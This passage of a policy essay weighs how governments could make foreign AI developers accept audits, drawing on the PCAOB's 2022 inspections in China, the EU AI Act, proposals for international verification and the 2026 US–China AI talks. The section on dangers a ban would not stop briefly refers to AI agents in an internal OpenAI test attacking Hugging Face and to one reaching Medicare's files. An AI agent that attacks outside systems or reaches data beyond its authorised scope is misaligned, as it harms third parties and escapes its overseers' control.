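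Suppose the audit takes $20 million of staff time and carries a 1 percent chance of a leak that would cost the developer $20 billion, so A is $220 million. Suppose q is 0.6. The table shows three markets, and all the numbers are invented.

| Market | M | b | Expected loss from refusing | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mid-sized country, hosted service | $50 million | 0.9 | $27 million | No |
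| Large bloc, hosted service | $1 billion | 0.9 | $540 million | Yes |
| Large bloc, mostly open weights | $1 billion | 0.2 | $120 million | No |

A mid-sized country acting alone probably can't make a developer accept audits, but it can pool its market with others, as the members of the European Union do. Protecting secrets may help just as much, because most of the cost in this example comes from the risk of leaks, which a harsher penalty would not reduce. If better security cut the chance of a leak to 0.1 percent, A would fall to $40 million, and the open-weight developer in the third row would accept too.

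For some pairs of countries, AI developers in one have almost no business to lose in the other. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so the Chinese government cannot threaten them with the loss of customers there.

q depends on how well the country can manage without the model. The FDA has exempted drugs from its bans to avert shortages, and a government whose hospitals or tax offices ran on one foreign model would face similar pressure. Replacing a model should usually be easier than replacing a sterile injectable drug, because a rival with spare computing power can serve new customers without building a factory. But an organisation that has built its software around one model must retest everything before switching. A government could make the threat of a ban more believable by requiring important users to keep a tested second supplier.

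Fear of retaliation also lowers q. In November 2026, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred name for AI. A smaller country that threatened to ban an American model over a refused audit would have to expect a dispute with the US government as well as with the company.

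### Dangers that a ban would not stop

A defective drug harms the people who take it, so an import ban protects patients even if the plant never improves. A ban on an AI model may protect nobody, because a model running abroad can still harm people in the country that bans it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test inside OpenAI. Even if Australia had blocked every OpenAI product, an OpenAI agent in another country could still have reached Medicare's files over the internet.

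The harm may also come from someone other than the developer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The report gives no examples, but the claim is plausible because criminals can run open-weight models from almost anywhere. A US ban on the same model would stop law-abiding users but not these criminals.

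For dangers like these, threatening a ban is useful only for getting the developer to admit auditors. Once a government imposes the ban, the developer has nothing more to lose in that market and less reason to cooperate.

A government can put pressure on developers that sell nothing to its citizens if it controls something they have to buy, most obviously advanced chips. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to these chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In principle, the US could offer chips in exchange for audits. At present it uses the controls to keep a technological lead, and a developer that expects to be denied chips whatever it does has no reason to accept audits.

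Access to chips may also become weaker leverage the more the United States uses it. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the United States could still bargain with chips for some time.

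### How China came to admit American audit inspectors

Even a developer that wants to accept an audit may need its government's permission. The best evidence on whether China would give it comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the PCAOB (2022) said its access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had "always been obstructed".

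Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections, the US government would ban trading in the shares of companies that used the uninspected auditors. The PCAOB made the first such finding in 2021. On August 26, 2022, it signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Congress later shortened the period from three years to two.

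The law penalized the listed companies, although the Chinese government was the one refusing. About 200 China-based companies might have had to leave American exchanges, according to Rappler (2023). That gave them a reason to want their government to compromise.

The PCAOB treated the signed agreement as a promise that it still had to test. Before it would declare that it had complete access, it required three things:

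- it alone would choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities;
- its staff would see complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and could keep what they needed;
- its staff could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and deliberately chose types that China had previously withheld, such as audits of large state-owned companies. The firms learned of the first selections only after the August agreement. That still gave them some notice, but inspectors added three more audits after the work had begun, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. They also asked for copies of documents halfway through and again at the end, to check that China would let the papers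 leave. In December 2022, the board declared it had complete access.

In all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, the PCAOB believed that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work on the company's accounts or financial controls. The PCAOB inspected only these eight audits, chosen partly for their risk, so the results do not show how common such failures were across China. The board said that it often finds high rates of deficiencies when it first inspects a country.

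Within a year, in November 2023, the PCAOB (2023) announced $7.9 million in fines against three China-based firms and four individuals. Its largest previous fine on a China-based firm had been $50,000. It fined PwC's Hong Kong and mainland firms $7 million for failing to stop staff from sharing answers to internal training tests. More than 1,000 people had taken part in Hong Kong alone, and the board learned of it through the 2022 inspections. The third firm, Shandong Haoxin, had promised a client a clean opinion on three years of accounts before the client hired it. By then, the board had inspected firms that audited 99 percent of the relevant companies by market value.

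This is strong evidence that the threat worked. China had refused access for years, but it agreed within two years of a law that would otherwise have closed a market its companies valued. Most of the detail comes from the PCAOB, which had reason to present the inspections as a success. But if the PCAOB had wanted only to please Congress, it could have announced success in August without testing anything.

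China could also limit what it opened to inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Inspectors could still examine other state-owned companies, but the departures show how a host government can withdraw its most sensitive organisations from a market and then open the rest to inspection. An AI developer with military work could similarly avoid audits by giving up foreign sales.

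American officials have since questioned whether access is as complete as it looked. In February, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, the first visit by a head of the board, and watched inspections in Shanghai (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*). The American side insisted that it had not lowered its standards and that cooperation depended on continued full access (Caixin, 2026, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*).

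The arrangement was still working after four years, and inspectors who had started in Hong Kong were now on the mainland. The PCAOB can reverse its finding at any time if China obstructs inspections, so the original threat remains.

### Why a laboratory is harder to open than an accounting firm

An AI regulator could adopt the PCAOB's three requirements almost word for word, but a host government would have more to fear from each of them.

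| PCAOB requirement | Equivalent at an AI developer | What the host government might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Sole choice of what to inspect | Auditors pick the models, teams and incidents | Auditors could ask about secret or military projects |
| Complete papers, with copies to keep | Auditors take away code, training logs and test results | The copies could help a rival build a similar model |
| Interviews with everyone involved | Auditors question researchers in private | Researchers could reveal methods that exist in no document |

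Audit papers can contain state secrets, and China cited security for years as a reason to withhold them. But the papers mostly describe past transactions, and reading them would not enable a foreign government to run an oil company, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself.

China could protect the American listings of some 200 companies by opening the files of a few accounting firms. A government deciding whether to allow AI audits may have only a handful of frontier developers to protect, and it may care more about their technology than about their foreign sales. Chinese officials could also predict what the inspectors would ask for because accounting standards were well established, whereas there is no agreed list of what an AI auditor needs to see.

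Reciprocity would be another obstacle. China let American inspectors examine accounting firms there without sending its own inspectors to firms in New York. It would be much less likely to open an AI laboratory without similar access to American ones, and few policymakers in Washington would welcome Chinese auditors at OpenAI.

Some parts of an AI audit would be easier to accept. Inspectors could examine a developer's rules for approving releases or reporting incidents without access to the model's weights. They could also run safety tests on the developer's own computers and take away only the scores. In the accounting case, Hong Kong was a useful compromise location. AI auditors could similarly begin in a secure room that the host government controls, provided the auditors choose which records the developer's staff bring there.

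### Audit laws and proposals for international checks

Existing laws cover foreign developers based on where they sell. The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Illinois SB 315 can require audits of a foreign developer that does business in the state, but Illinois would struggle to enforce this against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

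The European Commission's power more closely resembles the FDA's because the Commission can close a large market to a developer, but it has little leverage over a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries, instead of companies, that regulate their AI developers to an agreed standard. Members could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. The paper takes aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies as models.

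This scheme is attractive because each government would inspect its own developers, so no foreign auditor would need to see their secrets. It would also put much more trade at stake than the sales of one AI company. But it works only if the certifying body can tell a strict national regulator from a lax one, as the FDA must when it decides whose inspections to rely on. The body might also have to refuse a certificate to a government whose cooperation it badly needs. Customs officers would have trouble telling whether an uncertified model had helped to design a car or write its software.

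In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that governments may not sign agreements on AI unless they can tell whether the others are complying. They look for ways to verify compliance without exposing sensitive information, and give much of their attention to the large data centres that frontier AI requires. These data centres are easier to find than software, and they need a lot of electricity and specialised chips.

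The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants an international agreement that prevents anyone from building superintelligent AI, because it believes that such an AI, built with anything like today's methods, would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys possible checks, including inspections of data centres, tracking of chips and interviews with staff. On MIRI's view, a market ban would not be enough, because a single developer that sells nothing could still cause the catastrophe.

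Someone who doubts MIRI's forecast can still accept the narrower point about developers that don't sell abroad. Checks on chips and data centres would reach those developers, but would reveal little about whether a company investigates its failed safety tests or protects its whistleblowers. They also depend on host governments' consent at least as much as laboratory visits do.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

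The United States and China, which have the most frontier AI developers, set up a dialogue in September 2026 on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The talks do not cover inspecting each other's companies. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely.

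On November 10, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would be a useful first step, since auditors from two countries cannot compare results until they agree on what makes a good test.

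The summit produced little in public. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Xi Jinping called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" were positive, but when reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

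The most specific result, Bessent said afterwards, was an agreement between the two leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. None of these accounts mentions an agreement on audits or says whether the exchange on testing took place.

The incident channel could still matter because a direct line between governments might shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case. But a government can pass on only what its developers tell it, and it may keep an embarrassing incident quiet. The channel would be more reliable if both countries required developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time and let someone independent check the logs. The PCAOB's agreement with China similarly became useful when inspectors tested it against the original papers.
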